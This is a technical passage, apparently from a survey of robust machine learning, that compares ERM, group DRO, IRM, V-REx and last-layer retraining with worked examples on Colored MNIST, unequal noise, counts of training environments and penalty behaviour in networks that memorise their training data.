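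These counts apply only if the test environment is drawn from the same population. Zheng's bound for new environments contains a term proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data does not reduce it. For the Colored MNIST test environment, this term is at least 1.6, which makes the bound uninformative.

### A game against changing mixtures

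A second theoretical argument drops the assumption of random draws. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a model.
2. An adversary chooses weights for the m environments, which define a mixture.
3. The learner's loss is the model's risk on that mixture, and the learner can use what the round revealed when choosing the next model.

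The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Agarwal and Zhang's method defines regret differently, comparing a model with the best one for each distribution.

By this measure, ERM does better than group DRO in the earlier example, where the correct answer is 0.5 in group A and 2 in group B. Group DRO always predicts 1.25, so its loss is 0.56 in every round. If the adversary plays A in 90% of rounds, the best fixed prediction is 0.65, with an average loss of 0.20, so group DRO's regret grows by 0.36 per round indefinitely. ERM predicts the average of the answers so far, and its average loss approaches 0.20.

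Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that ERM is minimax optimal, in the sense that its regret grows no faster than log T whatever mixtures of known environments the adversary plays, and no other strategy can guarantee slower growth. Restricting the adversary to these mixtures does not help the learner, because an adversary free to choose any suitably curved loss function forces the same rate of growth.

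They then let the weights go negative, as in MM-REx, which makes the game much harder. Suppose a model has a single parameter b, its risks in two environments are b² and b⁴ + b²/2, and the smallest allowed weight is λ_min = −1. Weights of 2 and −1 give a combined risk of 1.5b² − b⁴. When b is between −1 and 1, the adversary plays these weights, and the learner's loss is at least 0, although b = 2 would have given −10. Otherwise the adversary plays the first environment alone, and the loss is at least 1, although b = 0 would have given 0. Whatever the learner does, its regret after T rounds is at least T/2.

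Even if the adversary has to fix all its choices in advance, making the regret per round approach zero is NP-hard. With unlimited computing power, ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves regret of order √T, the best possible rate. The added difficulty of extrapolation is therefore mainly computational.

These theorems are less favourable to ERM than they sound. They require strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. Regret is also a better measure for a system that developers can keep updating than for one they deploy once. After nine rounds of A and one of B, ERM's loss on a new case from B is more than three times that of group DRO.

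The extrapolation result depends on negative weights, which count errors in a predictor's favor. In the example, b = 2 does best because its risk is very high in the environment with weight −1. A real hospital cannot have a negative risk, so the theorem may reflect this way of describing new environments more than the environments themselves. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly conclude that reweighting the training environments may be the wrong model of extrapolation to new domains. These objections undermine the perturbation set behind MM-REx, but they do not show that ERM extrapolates well.

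### Stable features that the last layer underuses

The theory above treats a model as a single unit, but experiments on networks suggest that ERM often learns the stable features and that its errors come from how the last layer weights them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

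| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds did badly on ordinary images, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained on images with no backgrounds.

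These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned bird features. A second experiment used no pretraining, and each image had a simple part, a handwritten 0 or 1, above a harder part, such as a coat or a dress. Only the harder part reliably indicated the label. When the two parts were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then used balanced data to fit a linear classifier to the network's features. The classifier identified the harder part well when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but failed when it was a photograph of a car or truck, unless at least 1% of the training images broke this correlation.

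Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last layer, comes from this work. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the layer on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data and average the weights. They tune only the strength of a penalty that removes unhelpful features. Compared with ERM, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, still below group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each of the two image datasets and by less than one on MultiNLI.

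Refitting the last layer cannot correct every problem. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, and when texture and shape conflict, a standard network classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Later work supports the claim that ERM learns useful features but is less positive about retraining the last layer as a remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that features learned by ERM were highly competitive with those learned by group DRO. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

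DFR also needs data in which the misleading pattern does not hold, so someone has to know what the pattern is or find examples that contradict it. ERM alone provides neither. Without balanced data, someone still has to choose a linear classifier that relies only on stable features. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest using features that predict well across all the training data, which is close to the aim of IRM and REx. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against retraining the whole network than against comparing environments.

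### Pretraining as a source of environments

Even when a developer has data from only four sources, ordinary training on the features of a large pretrained model may be enough. If the model was pretrained on a broad collection of images, that collection includes many more kinds of picture than the four sources do.

Results on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, fit this argument. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks by ERM that averaged 85.7% accuracy on the style left out of training. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) fitted only a linear classifier to the frozen features of much larger pretrained models. Pooled training reached 98.6% with the large version of CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions, matching the best published method. With DINOv2, which is pretrained on images alone, it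 reached 87.6% for the small version and 96.1% for the large one.

These results do not show whether the models generalise better or the test has become familiar. Pretraining collections probably contain many sketches and paintings, so the style held out for testing in PACS may not be new to the model. Such coverage is part of the argument for scale, but the benefit then extends only to conditions that pretraining covers. The vision-language models tested on SpuriVerse also had broad pretraining, yet they scored below chance on questions with misleading cues.

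Broad training data also doesn't guarantee that spurious patterns cancel out. As in the extended Colored MNIST example, exceptions have to be common enough in the pool to change which rule works best on average. If nearly all internet photographs of cows show them on grass, collecting more of them won't remove the association.

### Where pooling fails

The original Colored MNIST is the clearest counterexample, because ERM relies on colour no matter how much data its two training environments provide. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM reach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. When some inputs are effects of the target, or share hidden causes with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the desired solution for a class of polynomial models.

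*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* proposes the compromise of minimising a penalty only among models with the lowest possible training risk. This avoids the usual loss of accuracy in familiar environments, but in Colored MNIST it rules out the shape rule, which has a higher training risk than the colour rule.

Zhu and colleagues study a different failure, in which the correct answer depends on the environment. Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common kinds of reader, and that one calls certain sentences positive 90% of the time while the other calls them negative 90% of the time. A model given only the sentence is wrong half the time on these sentences, while a model also given the kind of reader is wrong 10% of the time.

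Their theorem gives a minimum for this advantage. Suppose that, for a model with information about the environment, the probability of the most likely label always exceeds that of the next by at least γ, and that two randomly chosen environments have different best labels with probability at least ε. The informed model's lowest achievable error is then at least γε/2 below that of pooled training. In the example, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. The actual advantage is 40. If one classifier is best in every environment, the advantage disappears, provided the model is flexible enough. Zhu and colleagues offer this as the reason ERM is hard to beat on standard image benchmarks.

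A test of the idea used 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated on a five-point scale. Pooled ERM reached 49.1% accuracy, and adding each rater's demographic profile to the input raised this to 90.5%. The size of the gain is surprising because D3G, which also uses the profiles, reached only 54.2%. On Amazon reviews, giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

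Robust methods have no advantage over pooling in these cases. Group DRO reached 49.1% on the rated sentences and IRM 48.1%, because both also predict from the text alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, pooled training reaches the lowest average error possible without information about the environment. No penalty can improve on that average if new environments come from the same population. REx can help only when new environments come from a different population, or when the goal is to limit risk in the worst environments.

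## Whether equal risks single out the stable features

When new environments come from a different population, equal training risks help only if the model relies on features whose relation to the target, Y, stays the same. Krueger and colleagues prove that a model with equal training risks relies on such features if Y is equally hard to predict in every environment and there are enough training environments.

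### Unequal noise

An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explains why equal noise matters. It uses the earlier chain X1 → Y → X2, in which each variable equals its cause plus noise, but gives the noise terms N1, N_Y and N2 separate variances.

The prediction aX1 + bX2 misses Y by (a + b − 1)N1 + (b − 1)N_Y + bN2. The noise terms are independent, so the expected squared error is

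(1 − a − b)²σ₁² + (1 − b)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²,

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the three noise terms. If the environments differ in only one variance, the risks are equal only when the factor in front of that variance is zero.

Suppose σ₂² is 1 in one training environment and 3 in the other, and the other two variances are 1. Equal risk then requires b = 0, and the lowest such risk comes from a = 1, which gives the causal model. If σ_Y² takes the values 1 and 3 instead, equal risk requires b = 1, and the lowest such risk comes from a = 0, which gives the anticausal model. This model copies the effect of Y and ignores its cause. The table compares both solutions with ERM trained on equal amounts of data from the two environments. The last column gives the risk in a new environment where σ₂² is 12 and the other variances are 1.

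| Varies in training | Method | a | b | Training risks | Risk at σ₂² = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂² | REx | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| σ₂² | ERM | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 and 0.78 | 1.78 |
| σ_Y² | REx | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 12 |
| σ_Y² | ERM | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 and 0.78 | 5.44 |

In the second case, REx's risk in the new environment is more than twice ERM's. Yet the anticausal model is a sensible choice if later environments differ only in σ_Y², as the training environments did. Its risk stays at 1 however noisy Y becomes, while the causal model's risk rises with the noise. Equal risks identify a predictor that is insensitive to the shifts seen in training. That predictor is the causal one only if those shifts affected the spurious features and did not change the noise in Y.

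Real environments usually differ in several ways at once. If σ_Y² and σ₂² both rise from 1 to 3, the risks differ by at least 1 for any choice of a and b. If σ_Y² rises from 1 to 3 while σ₂² falls from 3 to 1, then a = b = 1/2 gives a risk of 1 in both environments, even though the model gives the spurious feature as much weight as the cause.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the larger simulations from the IRM paper, with seven trials per setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights in the settings with no hidden causes and unmixed inputs. The correct weights on the effects are zero.

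| Method | X2 noise varies: causes | X2 noise varies: effects | Y noise varies: causes | Y noise varies: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.103 |
| REx | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 19.152 |
| REx with baseline | 0.816 | 1.417 | 0.771 | 1.036 |

REx was nearly as accurate as IRM when the noise in the effects varied, but its error on the effects was nearly 190 times IRM's when the noise in Y varied. The error may have been so large because equal risk gives a large weight to an effect that responds only weakly to Y. If X2 responds to Y with strength w instead of 1, equal risk requires b = 1/w.

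The last row of the table shows the results of an attempted fix. Krueger and colleagues subtracted the variance of Y in each environment, as a baseline, from that environment's risk. This reduced the error on the effects when the noise in Y varied, but it made the weights on the causes much worse and ruined the results in the settings where REx had worked.

The earlier three-variable example suggests why. The noise in both X1 and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the variance of Y is 20 and 40, which includes the part of Y that X1 explains. Subtracting these variances from the causal model's risks of 10 and 20 gives −10 and −20, which are still unequal. A model that always predicts zero has risks of 20 and 40, so its adjusted risks are both zero, and no other model with equal adjusted risks does better.

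The right baseline would be the noise in Y alone (10 and 20 in the two environments), but a developer would need to know the causal model to calculate it. Subtracting the lowest risk that any linear model achieves, as in minimax regret, doesn't help either, because that risk is almost the same in both environments (0.91 and 0.95).

Krueger and colleagues think the assumption that the process generating Y never changes is not too restrictive, and note that noise levels vary naturally in their simulated-robot tasks, where REx still beat IRM. But labels often differ in quality between sources. One hospital may confirm its diagnoses by biopsy while another relies on a single doctor's reading, and the rewards used to train language models are more reliable for some tasks than for others. In such cases, V-REx penalizes differences in unavoidable error as if they came from the model relying on something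 unstable.

### Counting environments

Even with equal noise, a few environments may not reveal which features are unstable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study this in a classification problem where the label y is 1 or −1. Given the label, all features are independent and normally distributed. The stable features have mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The unstable features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment. The model could in principle recover all the features from its input, and it has unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure comes from the objective.

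If the input is a linear function of the features and the model extracts features linearly, then, apart from degenerate cases, IRM recovers the stable features when there are more training environments than unstable features. In the same setting, if there are no more environments than unstable features and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features meets the IRM condition and has a lower training risk than the stable predictor.

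Suppose, for example, that there is one stable feature with mean y and two unstable features with means 2y and y in the first environment, which swap these means in the second. All variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. Each unstable feature changes between the environments, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. For a normally distributed feature with mean ym and variance v, the best weight in the log-odds is 2m/v. The best weights are therefore 3 on the sum and 2 on the stable feature in both environments.

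The stable feature alone gives an accuracy of 84.1%, the sum alone 98.3%, and the two together 99.0%. The combined predictor meets the IRM condition and has the same risk in both environments. It is also the best linear predictor for the pooled data, so ERM, group DRO, IRM and V-REx all produce it, whatever the penalty strength. If a new environment reverses the signs of the unstable means, making them −2y and −y, the combined predictor's accuracy drops to 6.8%.

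A third training environment in which both unstable features have mean 2y would prevent this. Their sum would have mean 4y there, and no other combination of the two has the same mean in all three environments. IRM and V-REx with strong penalties would both have to discard the unstable features. The earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than five environments for this problem, which has three inputs and one stable feature.

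Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the number of environments IRM needs in a simulation with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the unstable ones gave 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. When the researchers reversed that relation, IRM did about as badly as ERM if trained on fewer than six environments, but came close to the ideal stable predictor with more than six. At exactly six, it occasionally found the stable solution, perhaps because the competing predictor is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. IRM also often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty and the learning rate.

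Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only unstable features can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer training errors than the stable predictor. This happens if the right combination of unstable features separates the labels more clearly than the stable features do, and the labels are not too unbalanced. In their simulations, this advantage lasted until the number of environments reached roughly the number of unstable features minus σ_e² times the number of stable features. With 100 unstable features, 10 stable ones and a variance σ_e² of 1, that is about 90 environments.

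Both failures extend to V-REx, but the first requires the unstable features to have the same variance in every environment, as in the example above. The second needs no such condition, but it concerns error rates instead of the smooth loss that networks minimise. Combining the unstable features so that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same in every environment makes the error rates equal. Neither result proves that V-REx succeeds with one more environment. The REx theorem for linear models requires three environments per input.

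By these counts, the linear guarantee covers at most four unstable features for a developer with data from five hospitals. A medical image probably contains more than four, though nobody knows how many.

Kamath and colleagues need far fewer training environments because they assume more about how environments vary. They assume that inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that the probabilities of these values are analytic functions of some underlying parameters. An analytic function is so smooth that its values on a small region determine it everywhere. Under these assumptions, almost any two training environments are enough to identify which predictors satisfy the full IRM condition in every environment.

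Equal risks do not necessarily single out the stable features, even when environments vary continuously. In one counterexample, a parameter θ runs from 0 to 1. Changing θ affects only the first feature's reliability below 1/4 and only the second's above 1/4. The second feature would therefore look stable even with infinitely many training environments below 1/4. V-REx would also treat it as stable, because a model that uses it has constant risk across those environments.

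### Models that recognise their training environments

In the linear case, a developer can at least solve the problem by collecting data from more environments. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an example's unstable features lie close to their mean in some training environment. Otherwise it uses all the features, weighted as ERM would weight them.

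With many features, almost no training example triggers the second behaviour. If there are 100 unstable features, each with variance 1, an example typically lies about 10 units from its environment's mean. If "close" means within 14.1 units, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is nearly zero. V-REx has the same problem, because the error rates in different environments can differ by at most this fraction.

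A new environment can trigger the second behaviour on almost every example. Suppose there are five training environments and the new mean is at least 20 units from every training mean, for either label. Fewer than one new example in ten million then counts as close, and the model behaves like ERM on the rest. If the unstable features now point to the wrong label strongly enough, the model's error rate exceeds 97%.

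Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, but their proof shows only that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on these objectives. It does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise them. The result also extends beyond invariance, because the bad predictor and the ideal one agree on almost all the training data and are therefore hard to distinguish by any method based on training risks.

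### Two bits instead of images

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can produce a predictor that the full IRM condition rules out. Kamath and colleagues show this by reducing Colored MNIST to three variables, Y, X1 and X2, each equal to 1 or −1. X1 stands for shape and differs from Y equally often in every environment. X2 stands for colour, and how often it differs from Y depends on the environment.

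Take the predictor aX1 + bX2, with half the squared error as the loss. Let r be the average of X1Y, which is 1 minus twice the share of cases in which X1 disagrees with Y, and let s_e be the same quantity for X2 in environment e. The IRMv1 penalty is zero if, in every environment,

a² + b² + 2abrs_e = ar + bs_e.

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves 2abr = b. One possibility is b = 0, and then a is either 0 or r. The solution with a = r is the stable predictor. The other possibility, in a derivation that Léon Bottou contributed, is

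a = 1/(2r) and b = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4r²)).

Somewhat counterintuitively, these extra solutions exist only when the stable feature, X1, is highly reliable. They require r² above 1/2, which means that X1 disagrees with Y less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the usual Colored MNIST, X1 disagrees with Y 25% of the time, so this failure does not arise.

Suppose X1 disagrees with Y in 10% of cases everywhere, and X2 disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The table compares the resulting predictors. (The paper gives ERM's test risk as 0.28, but the predictor it lists has a risk of 0.30.)

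| Method | a | b | Training risks | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| V-REx, very large β | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, and strengthening its penalty increases that reliance. This happens because the penalty only measures whether multiplying all predictions by the same number would help. In the second training environment, the two bits agree 70% of the time. When they agree, the IRMv1 predictor gives ±0.96, but the best value is ±0.93. When they disagree, it gives ±0.29, but the best value is ±0.50. It is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in the derivative with respect to the multiplier. Adding training environments does not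 help as long as colour disagrees with Y in less than about 29% of cases on average.

The harm in this example is to the model's confidence. ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all give answers with the same sign as X1, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment.

V-REx avoids this failure. Only the term bs_e(ar − 1) in its risk depends on the environment, so equal risks require b = 0 or a = 1/r. Of these solutions, the stable predictor, with b = 0 and a = r, has the lowest risk. The risk is also linear in s_e, so if it is equal in two environments with different values of s_e, it is equal in all of them. However, the training risks differ only slightly here, so the penalty has to be very strong. Even at β = 10,000, V-REx gives colour a weight of about 0.05.

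The problem is less clear in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method, with randomly chosen settings, on images built to match this example. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM. IRMv1's failure was easier to see when the network processed shape and colour separately, especially when colour was the stable feature. A similar failure occurs in theory with the logistic loss, but only if the stable feature disagrees with Y less than about 7.7% of the time.

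Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1, and prove that this removes the extra solutions from every two-bit problem of this kind. In their test on the image version, accuracy was 73.3% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv1 and 82.9% for V-REx alone, which agrees with the calculation that V-REx avoids these extra solutions. But V-REx alone failed on another of their examples, in which Y equals sin(X1) + 1 and X2 is irrelevant. With either penalty alone, the predictions depended on X2. Combining the penalties almost removed this dependence.

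### Several invariant predictors

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor, because more than one may satisfy its condition. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 are independent and take the values −1, 0 and 1, and Y is 1 or −1. In every environment, the average of Y is 0.3X1 given X1 alone and 0.3X2 given X2 alone. Both relations are stable, but a parameter θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, changes how often X2 is zero and therefore uninformative. With half the squared error as the loss, the predictor 0.3X1 has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while 0.3X2 has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ.

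If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM yields the predictor 0.3X2. As θ approaches 1/3, this predictor's risk approaches 0.5, which is no better than the risk of always predicting zero.

Between these two predictors, V-REx selects 0.3X1 if the penalty is strong enough, which for training environments with θ = −0.15 and θ = −0.05 means β above about 890. But equal risks do not single out X1 here, because the predictor 0.3X1 + 0.6X2 also has a risk of exactly 0.47 in every environment. The benefit and harm of using X2 cancel for every θ. The tie does not matter within this family of environments, but it would if the relation between X2 and Y later changed.

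### Sampling error

All these calculations assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, even a perfectly stable relation looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which shape disagrees with the label in 25% of cases and colour in 10%, 20% and 30%. With these exact figures, IRMv1 with an infinitely strong penalty finds the stable predictor. When they change the shape figures to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour figures to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%, the only predictor that meets IRMv1's condition exactly is the one that always predicts zero. Deviations of half a percentage point in the shape figures are typical of samples of about 7,500.

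V-REx has the same weakness as the penalty grows without bound. With the altered figures, the zero predictor again has the lowest risk among predictors whose risk is exactly equal in all three environments. At finite penalty strengths, the weight on shape declines gradually. In a V-REx model that uses only shape, it falls from 0.50 without a penalty to 0.25 at β of about 22,000, because sampling noise raises the penalty just as instability would.

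Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing the IRMv1 penalty with the sample size at a suitable rate, or relaxing the full IRM condition so that the classifier only has to be nearly optimal in each environment. They leave open how to implement the second idea. For V-REx, β has to be large enough to remove a spurious feature but small enough not to penalize sampling noise. If the sample is small and the training environments differ only slightly, as in the example with 20% and 25%, there may be no β that does both.

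## Whether the penalties still act in networks that fit their training data

Most examples so far use models too simple to memorise their data. A large network can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its training risk is then close to zero in every environment. V-REx, IRMv1 and group DRO detect unstable features through the training risks or their derivatives, so memorisation removes the information they rely on.

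### How the penalties vanish

Suppose a network trained with the log loss gives the correct label log-odds of 10 on every example in one environment and 9 on every example in the other. Its risks are about 0.00005 and 0.00012. At β = 10,000, V-REx multiplies the two environments' gradients by 0.61 and 1.39, so training keeps lowering both risks, much as ERM would. With risks of 0.2 and 0.6, the multipliers at the same β would be −1,999 and 2,001. The squared derivative that IRMv1 penalises is about 0.0000002 in the first environment and 0.0000012 in the second, and the gap between the two risks, which group DRO could act on, is about 0.00008. These figures are the same whether the network recognises digits, follows colour and memorises the exceptions, or memorises everything.

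*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that, for IRMv1, a low training risk guarantees a small penalty, whatever features produced it. The penalty in each environment is g², where g is the derivative of that environment's risk with respect to the dummy scale. If L is an upper bound on how fast g changes with the scale, moving the scale by |g|/L in the downhill direction lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk cannot fall below zero, so g² is at most 2L times the risk. In Colored MNIST, colour alone cannot bring the risk near zero, so the network has to memorise examples before this bound makes the penalty small. Where a spurious feature is almost perfectly reliable in training, the penalty is small even without memorisation.

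In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues describe training a network on Colored MNIST by ERM and tracking the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties without including either in the objective. Given enough training time, both penalties fell towards zero, although networks trained this way do very badly when the colours reverse.

The penalties vanish only on the training examples. On new images from the same two environments, a network that relies on colour would still make more errors in one than in the other. Preventing the network from memorising the training examples therefore preserves this difference during training, which is why group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation. A penalty can also affect which features the network learns before the difference disappears, so it matters when the penalty is applied.

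### Raising the penalty at the right time

In their Colored MNIST experiments, Krueger and colleagues began with a weak penalty and raised it sharply partway through training, lowering the learning rate in proportion. Test accuracy depended heavily on when they raised the penalty, and the best time was after about 100 epochs. Each update used all the data, so 100 epochs meant about 100 gradient steps.

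Training accuracy reached 85% within a few epochs, the level that colour alone allows, while accuracy in the test environment was 15%. Accuracy on greyscale images kept improving, which shows that the network was still learning about shape even though its predictions followed colour. Later, training accuracy rose above 85%, which neither colour nor shape can explain, so the network had begun to memorise training examples. The best time to raise the penalty was when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen.

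Raising the penalty too early impedes learning. Before the network has learned useful features, a constant prediction is the easiest way to satisfy either penalty, because its risk is equal across environments when the classes are balanced and rescaling it cannot lower the risk. The penalty then keeps the network at that prediction. This probably explains why V-REx did so much worse when Eastwood and colleagues left out the initial period of ordinary training.

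Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when overfitting begins, since a developer can observe this without test data. They based this rule on Colored MNIST runs and left testing it on another task to future work. In their simulated-robot experiments, they instead tuned the delay before raising the penalty and chose 10,000 iterations.

### What each penalty does to a weak feature

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse these objectives with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it heats up. The theory approximates the energy by a polynomial in the magnetisation, keeping only the lowest powers, which dominate when the magnetisation is small. Wang and colleagues treat the training objective as the energy and the model's reliance on a feature as the magnetisation, and expand the objective around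 a model that ignores the feature. A network starts near this point if its initial weights are small, and ends near it if a penalty almost eliminates its reliance on the feature.

Their simplest model has two layers with one weight each and predicts wθX from a feature X. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk is

R_e = R_e(0) − c_e wθ + ½ q_e w²θ²,

where R_e(0) is the risk of always predicting zero, c_e is the average of XY and q_e is the average of X². Weight decay, a form of ℓ2 penalty, adds ½μ(w² + θ²). The term in wθ is of second order because it multiplies two small weights, and the term in w²θ² is of fourth order. Near zero, the second-order terms decide whether the feature grows. In ERM it grows if the average of c_e is larger in size than μ.

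A strong enough second-order penalty can therefore hold a feature's weight at exactly zero. A fourth-order penalty is too weak near zero to do this and only limits the weight's size. If R_e(0) is the same in every environment, the V-REx penalty starts at fourth order, with the variance of c_e as its coefficient. The IRMv1 penalty also starts at fourth order, but its coefficient is the average of c_e², which is positive for any predictive feature, including a perfectly stable one. Group DRO adds no penalty but changes the second- and fourth-order terms by reweighting the environments.

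Colour and shape, the two features of Colored MNIST, show the difference. We treat each as an input equal to 1 or −1 and consider it alone. For colour, c_e is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.5 in both. The table gives the value of wθ that training reaches from a start near zero, with μ = 0.2 and each penalty multiplied by 25 and added to the mean risk. It includes IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' gradients.

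| Method | Lowest order affected | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Group DRO | Second | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| V-REx | Fourth | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 | Fourth | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IGA | Second | 0 | 0.30 |

IGA reduces the weight on colour to zero. V-REx only shrinks it, and would leave a weight of 0.02 even with a multiplier of 1,000. Group DRO cannot reduce it below 0.40, because colour is useful even in the environment where it is least reliable.

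Without ordinary training first, IRMv1 suppresses both features, so the model predicts almost the same value for every input. Krueger and colleagues saw the same failure when they raised the penalty too early. If ordinary training first brings the weight on shape to 0.30, the same penalty then raises it to 0.48, close to 0.5, where the penalty is zero. A model with only colour would also keep its feature, at a weight of 0.68, so IRMv1 works only if the model can switch to shape. V-REx does not stall like this in the one-feature model, so its poor result without a warm-up must have a cause that the model leaves out, such as layers shared between features.

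If the risk of predicting zero, R_e(0), differs between environments, V-REx also has a second-order term that can increase the pull towards an unstable feature. This term adds twice the penalty strength times the covariance of R_e(0) and c_e to the pull. In the earlier three-variable example with varying noise in Y, the average pull towards X2, the effect of Y, is 30. A V-REx penalty of strength 1 raises it to 130, because using X2 helps most in the environment with the higher risk. Binary classification with the log loss avoids this problem, since a model that always predicts 50% has a risk of ln 2 in every environment.

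### Tests of the theory on small networks

The theory assumes very few features and does not model memorisation. Wang and colleagues tested its predictions on artificial data with 256 or 8,192 examples in each of four environments, using two-layer linear models and networks with up to three hidden layers of 32 units. The theory's main distinction held in the networks, where second-order penalties could remove the unstable feature at a finite strength, while fourth-order penalties mostly shrank it. The strengths at which this happened varied between networks, and very strong penalties often had effects that the lowest-order terms do not predict.

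Wang and colleagues' largest test used MNIST digits with a bright marker in one corner as the misleading feature. As in Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels were wrong. The marker's correlation with the label averaged 0.70 across the four training environments and was −0.70 in testing. The network had two hidden layers of 390 units. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect digit recognition would score 0.75 because of the wrong labels.

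In one version, every environment contained the same digit images with the same wrong labels, so only the markers differed. V-REx reduced the network's response to the marker to 0.6% of its level under ERM and reached a test AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.215 for ERM. In the other version, each environment had its own images, matched for digit and general appearance. At one of the better penalty strengths, V-REx reduced the response to 8.8% of its ERM level, but its test AUC was only 0.545, with a range of 0.505 to 0.637 over five runs.

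The drop suggests that V-REx has difficulty separating the effect of the marker from chance differences between sets of images, which would also be a problem with most real datasets. The second version also had a quarter as many images per environment, which may account for part of the drop. In both versions the penalty acted at full strength from the first step, so a warm-up is not always necessary. In the first version, IRMv1 damaged digit recognition at lower penalty strengths than V-REx did, as IRMv1's fourth-order term would suggest.

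### Limiting memorisation and balancing the objectives

The most direct remedy is to make memorisation harder. Yoshida and Slavakis describe two variants of IRM that do this. Sparse IRM prunes the network to reduce its capacity, and Bayesian IRM trains a distribution over models instead of a single one. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared both with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. Average accuracy over several test environments was 67.7% for Sparse IRM, 67.9% for Bayesian IRM and 67.1% for IRMv1.

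Another approach is to give the network varied features before the penalty takes effect. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to make results more stable by constructing diverse starting points for training. A simpler version is to use ordinary training until the penalty takes effect.

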